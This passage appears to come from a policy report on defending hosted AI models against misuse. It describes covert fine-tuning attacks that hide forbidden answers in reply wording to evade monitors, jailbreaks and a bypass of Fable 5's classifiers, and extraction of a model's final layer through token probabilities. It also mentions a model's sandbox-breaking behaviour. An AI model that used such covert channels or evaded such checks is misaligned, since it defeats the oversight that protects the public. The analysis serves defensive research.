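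A pointwise check judges whether a single training example, or a single exchange between the customer and the finished model, looks harmful or suspicious. An attack can evade these checks if every sample follows the provider's rules and contains a reply that the original model would have been reasonably likely to give. A provider that flagged such samples would also flag ordinary customers.

Harmless replies can still carry information. Suppose a model has four common ways of wording the same reply and normally picks among them more or less at random. Fine-tuning can make its choice depend on the answer to a forbidden question that appears in the prompt. Someone who reads one exchange sees an acceptable request and an acceptable reply, while the customer knows what each wording stands for. Let $V$ be the wording and $A$ the right answer to a question with four equally likely options. Before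 training, the wording carries no information about the answer, so $I(V;A) = 0$. After training, it can carry up to

$$I(V;A) = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits},$$

which is enough to identify the answer. The connection between $V$ and $A$ is a pattern across many exchanges, and a check that sees only one of them has nothing to compare it with.

The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the provider allows harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it. The other is that the model's normal replies vary in ways that recur from question to question, which is true of most language models in use. A provider could make the first assumption false by refusing all such requests, but then a company that moderates online forums could no longer use the model to sort threats from jokes. Banning harmful text only from the training files is less disruptive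 but also less effective. When Davies and colleagues trained on files with no harmful text, their attacks still produced correct answers to between 69% and 97% of the forbidden questions with their monitors running.

They tested the attacks on GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, with multiple-choice questions about making improvised explosives and violating copyright. OpenAI's screening accepted the training files. The researchers then added two monitors built on OpenAI's o1-mini, one to look for exchanges that broke OpenAI's rules and the other for exchanges that seemed unusual. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a refusal or a block, for two versions of the new attack and two older attacks in which the customer and the model communicate in code. Guessing would score about 25%.

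| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New attack, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 87.2% |
| Older attack, letter cipher | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 28.2% |
| Older attack, text hidden in verse | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

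Monitoring made the older attacks much less useful because coded text looks odd even to a reader who can't decode it. A stronger monitor, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could often decode the customer's messages too. Monitoring reduced the usefulness of the new attacks much less, and the researchers attributed most of the remaining blocks to monitor errors.

These results support the argument about pointwise checks, but the scores make the practical threat look larger than it is. GPT-4o had written the explosives questions and answers itself, and the researchers kept those on which two other models agreed. The 98.4% score therefore means that the retrained model revealed answers it already had, some of which may be wrong. Each exchange also reveals only two bits, so the customer must already have a question with four plausible answers, and gets back only the letter of one of them. Davies and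 colleagues outline a way to spell out longer answers but did not test it, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one available.

### Checks on whole jobs and accounts

Several other protections fall outside the argument because they don't judge samples one by one. For example, a provider could monitor a whole account for a statistical connection between the wording of replies and the questions in the prompts. Davies and colleagues made this connection harder to detect by teaching GPT-4o mini up to nine wordings for each answer, with little loss of accuracy. They did not build a monitor that looks across samples, so we can't tell from this work how well one would perform. A customer could also mix the exchanges with a large amount of ordinary traffic.

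The argument also doesn't apply to vetting customers, which depends on who the customer is and what they need the model for. Davies and colleagues don't discuss vetting, but they list other defences that might help, including training methods that make a model harder to retrain and classifiers that run on its activations.

Their list also includes tests of the finished model, which OpenAI and Microsoft already run. It is hard to know what to ask in these tests, because a retrained model may refuse every standard question and answer harmfully only when a request has the form used in training. Egler and colleagues tried to solve this with an auditing agent, a language model that investigates each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the result. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training file, question the model before and after training, and adapt a standard safety test to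 what it found in the file. If the file taught a code, the agent could write its test questions in that code.

The agent audited eight attacks and five innocent jobs, all trained through OpenAI's service and all able to evade the existing defences. It audited each job 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider must then choose the score at which to block a job. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. The table shows the share of audits that caught an attack at three false-alarm rates.

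| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file, both models and an adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent that could adapt the test did far better than the standard test alone. But the best detection rate, 56.2% with all the tools, depends on allowing a single false alarm. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of innocent jobs, so one false alarm is a rate of 1%, and allowing none lowers detection to 6.2%. The third row changes much less with the threshold, so its 45% to 48% is probably a better guide to what the method can do.

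Even a 1% false-alarm rate could be a problem for a large service. If ten in every 10,000 jobs were malicious, an agent with the 56.2% detection rate would catch five or six and flag about 100 innocent ones. A provider could have people review the flagged jobs, which seems manageable at that scale, but the attacks the agent missed would go through. Some of the false alarms were partly right, since innocent fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The eight attacks did not include the one designed by Davies and colleagues.

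### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company notified customers on 7 May 2026 and blocked new jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

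The page gives no reason. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster, and that fewer customers needed fine-tuning. The quoted passages don't mention safety. The service also didn't support OpenAI's newest models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer complained that ordinary fine-tuning covered only versions of GPT-4.1 and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning only o4-mini.

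The closure blocks the method that Qi's team and FAR.AI used. Attackers without an existing account have been unable to use it since May. Those who had already retrained a model can keep querying it until OpenAI retires its base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will leave the API on 14 January 2027. If that date holds, customers' versions of those models should stop working just over a week after the last training jobs.

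Keeping the weights secret did provide one protection, because OpenAI can withdraw a customer's retrained model along with the original, which no developer can do with a downloaded copy. The Stanford brief's comparison with open models is therefore more accurate about how easy it is to remove refusals than about what happens afterwards.

Other companies still sold fine-tuning after OpenAI's announcement. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google offered it for Gemini through Vertex AI and Amazon offered it for Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft continued to document its service. FAR.AI tested earlier models and the checks in place in 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how well these services resist attack now.

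## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model behind two interfaces

Murphy and colleagues thought that a simple filter on the models' replies would have stopped their fine-tuning attacks. Anthropic relied heavily on filters in June 2026, when it released one model as two products. The public gets Claude Fable 5, with filters covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Vetted organisations get Claude Mythos 5, with some of those filters switched off. The filters would not hinder someone who had the weights, but published tests suggest that they make attacks by prompt slow and expensive, though probably not impossible.

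### The June 2026 release

Anthropic had held back an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. From April it offered that model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the programme had roughly 50 members at first and 150 by June.

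Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they have the same weights, and Fable 5 adds new safety classifiers. When a classifier detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The same happens with work on building other frontier language models and with suspected distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable's answers.

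In early data, Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting. It says Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests rerouted could be quite different. The figure also doesn't show how many of the rerouted requests were harmful.

Mythos 5 still has some safeguards, which vary by customer. Glasswing partners, mostly cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, got a version without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones on. It chose the participants in consultation with the US government.

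Li and colleagues suggested giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. Anthropic needs only one set of weights, and it can change what a customer may do without retraining. The drawback is that Fable 5 keeps all its hazardous abilities, so a user who gets past the classifiers reaches the same model that Mythos customers use.

### One request through the system

The table shows what each layer adds to refusal training when a Fable 5 user asks for code that would exploit a flaw in a company's mail server.

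| Layer | What happens to the request | What refusal training can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The account has Fable 5, so the classifiers apply | Treat a vetted security firm differently from a stranger |
| Classifier on the request | It detects exploit development and stops Fable 5 from answering | Block a request that the model itself would have answered |
| Rerouting | Opus 4.8 receives the request, with its own safeguards | Hand the request to a less capable model |
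| Classifier on the answer | If the request had got through, this check could still stop the reply | Catch a harmful answer after a prompt has defeated the training |
| Log | Anthropic keeps the prompt and reply for 30 days | Connect this request with earlier ones |
| Account enforcement | Anthropic can restrict or close the account | Stop the user from trying again |
| Update | If the attack worked, Anthropic can retrain the classifier | Fix the weakness for every user without changing the model |

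Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request. They should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing. They allow many low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, but still block a large fraction of them. They should allow routine work such as debugging. The mail-server request is high-risk, so the classifier should block it even if the user works for the company and has permission, because Fable 5 has no good way to confirm that.

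Like the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues tested, a classifier needs a threshold for blocking. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block a wide band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. This is meant to ensure that a jailbreak that has only a small effect on the classifier reaches only material in this band.

Running a large classifier on all traffic would be expensive. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that for Claude Opus 5, a model from later in 2026, Anthropic uses a small probe to read the model's internal activations on every request, and a second model judges only the exchanges that the probe flags. The checks include files, search results and anything else the model reads. Reading activations requires the weights, so Anthropic is using its own weight access for defence.

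Rerouting a request to Opus 4.8 withholds only the difference in ability between the two models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 handles them. An attacker whom the classifiers catch can still try to jailbreak Opus 4.8, but gains little by doing so if other companies' models are about as capable.

The log is meant to help catch attacks that no single exchange would reveal, such as the one Davies and colleagues ran through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on its most capable models, some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Stored traffic makes it possible to check across requests, but someone still has to build a check that recognises the pattern.

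Closing accounts matters because most attacks take many attempts. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt gets the account closed. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is

$$s = \frac{p}{p + d - pd}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and no closures, a patient attacker succeeds eventually. If one failure in ten leads to a closure, $s$ falls to about 9%, and the attacker needs about 11 accounts on average. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that closures help much less if new accounts are easy to open. *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026), an article on the product's first weeks, reported criticism that frontier AI services had almost no way to verify who their users were.

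### The first bypass

Within three days, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and on 12 June applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

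Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only its safety margin. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with other public models.

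It also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though that rate may not hold for variations on the technique. The classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier in place for all users.

The suspension was possible only because Anthropic hosted the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Justified or not, the order showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours.

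### What changed by November

Anthropic's first large revision was to the biology safeguards. At launch, the company had blocked almost all biology requests, including harmless ones, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results could now reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The revision was finished about two months after launch and did not change Fable 5's weights.

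Versions 5.1 and 5.2 brought new models as well as new safeguards. Fable 5.1 was released around the start of September. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it because it was better at cybersecurity, but still expected fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they again share one model. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

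| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | Fable 5 | Fable 5.2 |
| Weights | Same as Mythos 5 | Same as Mythos 5.2 |
| Cybersecurity requests go to | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology requests go to | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Reported rate | Rerouting in under 5% of sessions | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |
| Who can get Mythos | Glasswing partners, with a few biology researchers to follow | Also organisations that pass cybersecurity or life-sciences vetting |
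| Data retention | 30 days, with no opt-out | 30 days by default, with temporary exceptions for some businesses |

The two reported rates measure different things, so they can't be combined into a current share of sessions. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1. A more accurate classifier could block far less and still stop the same attacks, but a drop this large could also come from a higher threshold, which would let more attacks through. We can only distinguish these explanations by testing the safeguards against determined attackers.

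### Attacks through the interface

Before the June launch, Anthropic and outside testers attacked Fable 5 using queries alone. An external partner sent harmful requests about planning cyberattacks and developing exploits, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic also offered the public rewards for finding jailbreaks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a total of about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

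An automated attacker did better when it had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. SC Media reports that it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Many of the tasks were very simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

These results are encouraging, but according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief period of testing. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reported universal jailbreaks for every system the Institute had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

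The Institute's experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on one leading system, and over seven hours on another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new technique. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the increase in time a roughly 40-fold improvement.

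That comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, gave five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These are also the times needed to develop a new attack, and someone who obtains the finished prompt may need only minutes. However, a novice would need far longer than the Institute's experts to develop one, and testers who work with a company's permission presumably don't risk losing their accounts.

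More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies. But the Institute also found that some hosted systems were compromised about as quickly as open-weight ones. Hosting lets a company build stronger defences, but some companies have done little to build them.

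Attackers continued to succeed in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak a less useful measure of security. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's documentation, says the Institute then found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing. Some took only hours to develop, and they did not appear to reduce the model's performance on offensive-security tests. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks.

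For Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is weaker than its June claim that nobody had found a universal one. Critical is the top level of a five-level scale that Anthropic drafted after the Amazon episode. Ratings depend on how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak can therefore work on many tasks and still not be rated critical.

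Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 also suggest that rerouting limits the damage from successful attacks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about that release, paddo (2026) notes that every successful attack in one set of tests ran on the fallback model, so the attackers had not beaten the safeguards of the model they presumably wanted.

### A stolen account and stolen weights

If thieves copied the weights, none of the layers in the table above would apply to their copy. They could run the model on their own hardware without classifiers, logs or accounts that Anthropic could close, and they would not receive Anthropic's later patches. Only the refusal training would remain, and in experiments on smaller models a few steps of fine-tuning removed most of its effect. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, thieves who stole either one would have the restricted product,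 with fewer limits than any of its approved customers.

Thieves who stole a Mythos customer's login would get much less than thieves who stole the weights. They could ask questions under relaxed safeguards without needing a jailbreak, but they could not copy the model, retrain it or switch off its remaining safeguards. Their access would end when Anthropic closed the account. If the customer's traffic was stored, investigators could read the thieves' requests and warn the likely victims, though nobody could take back exploit code the model had already written.

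Such a theft might be hard to notice, because approved security firms ask about exploits every day and a thief's requests could easily pass for theirs. Anthropic would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar location or a sudden change of target. A dishonest employee at an approved firm would be even harder to detect.

One way to reduce this risk is to give customers the model's output without letting them prompt it. In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that users who receive only the results pose a much lower risk than users who can prompt the model directly. Enterprise customers can therefore use the scanner without the vetting that direct access requires.

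However, a suggested fix reveals where the flaw is, and Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere that attackers can sometimes build exploits from patches. The scanner is meant for code the customer owns. Its safety depends partly on enforcing that rule, which is difficult for open-source code that anyone can copy.

### False alarms, stored data and the choice of trusted users

Classifiers also hinder legitimate users. paddo points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote, although paddo says the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. Biologists lost more, since according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models, except for the first participants in a vetted programme.

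Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks too much. It says it chose broad safeguards so that everyone else could use the model sooner, and that an answer from Opus is better than a refusal. The reductions in August and November support its promise to narrow the blocks, and also show how many of the earlier blocks it later considered unnecessary.

Data retention caused a different dispute. Forrester pointed out that the 30-day rule overrode some businesses' contracts, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or replies. Anthropic replied that it would use the data only for safety, not train models on it, log every time an employee looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises don't help a customer who is legally barred from letting a supplier keep the data.

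By September, Anthropic had relaxed its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the change to pressure from businesses and noted that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Anthropic is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until it is ready, eligible businesses can use Fable models for internal work with no data retention. The classifiers still screen their requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has less data for detecting an attack spread over many requests.

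The broadest objection is that one company decides what counts as dangerous and who can be trusted. Forrester complained that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of the safeguards "without any real public governance structure", even though its customers depend on them. This concern became concrete at launch. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that Anthropic's original system card described a safeguard that would, in a narrow set of cases, alter queries and steer the model without telling the user. The safeguard was meant to avoid helping other developers build frontier models. After a strong public reaction, Anthropic replaced it within 48 hours with visible rerouting.

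Hiding a safeguard has a security advantage, because attackers who are notified that a classifier caught them can adjust their next attempt. But customers can't judge whether to rely on a model's answers if they don't know when the provider is making those answers worse. Someone running a downloaded model can at least test it without wondering whether a server will treat the next request differently.

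Anthropic says it consults the US government as it expands access. It has also called for a transparent statutory process, based on technical facts, that would let governments block unsafe releases. Such a process would put some limits on companies, but it wouldn't settle who should get Mythos or how a rejected applicant could appeal. Shevlane's suggestion that governments or independent bodies set the access rules would address these questions more directly.

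OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A security firm that either Anthropic or OpenAI rejects can therefore apply to the other, though each company still decides who gets access.

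## Getting an equivalent model by theft, extraction, distillation or rebuilding

Anthropic can control who uses Mythos 5 only while nobody can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Thieves who copied the weights would have the exact model. Researchers using an ordinary interface have recovered a single layer of a commercial model, which is useless on its own. A rival can also train a separate model on the original model's answers. Coding agents can now rebuild some small scientific tools from published papers. Other developers also catch up over time. On cybersecurity tests, open-weight models have recently matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so keeping weights private probably gives only months of protection.

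### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from the US research organisation RAND, sets out the usual standard for judging how well a company guards its weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. A company at level 1 can fend off amateurs. Level 3 should hold against cybercrime syndicates and dishonest employees, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

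AI companies don't publish their level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that the most advanced might be starting on parts of level 4. If this one person's guess is right, a typical company could stop more than amateurs but shouldn't count on stopping a criminal syndicate or an insider, let alone a determined state. Level 5 seems some way off. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, a group called the SL5 Task Force is still building prototypes for it, and companies' security teams are trying to tighten security without slowing development.

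The size of the weights file makes theft a little easier to detect. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying that out of a building at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours, which gives a company that monitors its outgoing traffic a chance to notice. The methods used to build the model are much easier to take. In a follow-up report, RAND points out that these "algorithmic insights" exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Someone who steals only the methods still has to pay for data and computing, and then decides which safeguards the new model gets.

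Of the four routes, only theft yields the original model with all its abilities, and the stolen copy runs without the filters on the company's servers. The copy might not spread, because a state that stole it for its own hackers would have good reason to keep the theft quiet. A criminal, though, might sell the file or post it online.

### Extraction through token probabilities

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out some of the weights of commercial models from token probabilities, without breaking into any systems.

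The attack exploits the last step of a language model's calculation. Before choosing each token, the model has a list of $h$ numbers, its final activations, where $h$ is the model's width. It multiplies this list by a grid of weights $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. For example, an early Llama model with seven billion weights had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

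Suppose a tiny model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, and an attacker sends it three prompts:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{W}\;\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{activations}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{scores}}$$

Each column on the right holds the four scores for one prompt, and the attacker sees only this grid. The third column equals the second minus the first, so the attacker learned nothing new from the third prompt. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because the model computes all four scores from only two numbers. The attacker can therefore find the width, two, by counting the independent columns. Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where new columns add almost nothing.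 On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, their method gave 2,047.

The attacker can also use the scores to recover the final layer, $W$, but not exactly. Blending the two columns of $W$ and adjusting the activations to compensate would leave every score the same, so the attacker can't tell which blend the company uses.

OpenAI returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Developers use this feature, called logit bias, to encourage or ban certain words. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers could work out the scores of all tokens. They ran the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

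| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. In separate work, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated, for less than $1,000, that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096.

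The final layer alone is very far from a usable copy. In the seven-billion-weight Llama model, it would hold about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Someone who had only that layer could not generate a sentence with it, so there would be no refusals to remove. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations deeper in the model are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of an attacker obtaining the final layer.

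OpenAI and Google still changed their interfaces to add defences after the researchers warned them. A customer on OpenAI's forum noticed, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that logit bias still affected what the model wrote but no longer changed the probabilities it returned. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about 4 March 2024. Google's later Gemini 3 models no longer provide token probabilities at all, according to a reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum. The reply described this as intended but gave no reason, so the decision may have had nothing to do with extraction.

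Withholding the probabilities means the attack requires more queries, but doesn't prevent it. The most precise version with probabilities took a quarter of a query per token score, and the best version without them took 3.7, about 15 times as many. Both versions needed logit bias. Withholding probabilities also hinders jailbreak searches that rely on them, but it prevents customers from using them to judge how confident a model is in its answer.

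### Distillation from ordinary answers

A rival can copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much different kinds of output reveal in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, on school mathematics problems until its score rose from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to teach the new skill to a fresh copy of the original model, using only what an interface might return.

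| What the copying model learned from | Share of the skill recovered | Equivalent test score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the likeliest tokens only | 12% | about 9% |
| Scores for every token | 56% | about 27% |
| The teacher's written solutions | 96% | about 43% |

When the copy was trained on the teacher's scores for every token, its predictions came to match the teacher's almost perfectly, but it gained only about half of the skill. Training on the written solutions worked better, probably because they set out the reasoning step by step. A provider that hides token probabilities still has to show customers the text they pay for. The experiment favoured the copier, since both models started from the same weights and the skill was narrow. A company that distils Claude has to start from a different model and usually wants many skills.

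On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the value of the data.

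The alleged methods would get around many of a hosted service's account controls. According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 appeared early that year. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the list, but the published dates can't all be right.

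The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5 redirects suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. Moonshot had only a few weeks to collect the data, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it for almost three weeks that month, and government testers had assessed K3 by late July. If the allegation is true, Fable 5's outputs probably went into the last stages of training and can't account for most of K3's knowledge.

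China rejected the accusation. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment. China's commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

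Both ministries could be partly right, because a company can distil other models and also do original work. It is unclear how much the distillation contributed. The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that it was central, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure its role. The number of tokens alone can't settle the question. Billions of tokens are a small part of the trillions used to train a large model, but worked solutions from a stronger model can teach far more per token than ordinary web text.

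The agencies advised US companies to detect suspicious traffic, share what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Anthropic dropped a hidden safeguard similar to the last of these measures from Fable 5 after a public outcry. A provider that secretly worsens its answers to suspected distillers will sometimes give worse answers to honest customers too.

### Whether safeguards survive distillation

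Filters, account checks and logs stay with the original provider, so a distilled model comes without them. It may still inherit the teacher model's refusals, because a student model learns from the answers in its training data, but this depends on which questions the distiller chooses. A company that collects solutions to programming and mathematics problems will collect very few refusals, while one that also collects replies to harmful requests could pass the teacher's refusals on.

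There is little direct evidence on whether a distilled model inherits the original model's refusals. Nie and colleagues measured only mathematics and programming. In FAR.AI's tests, the model DeepSeek distilled from R1 refused almost every harmful request until the researchers fine-tuned it. So a distilled model can refuse, but its refusals may have come from the model DeepSeek started with rather than from R1's answers.

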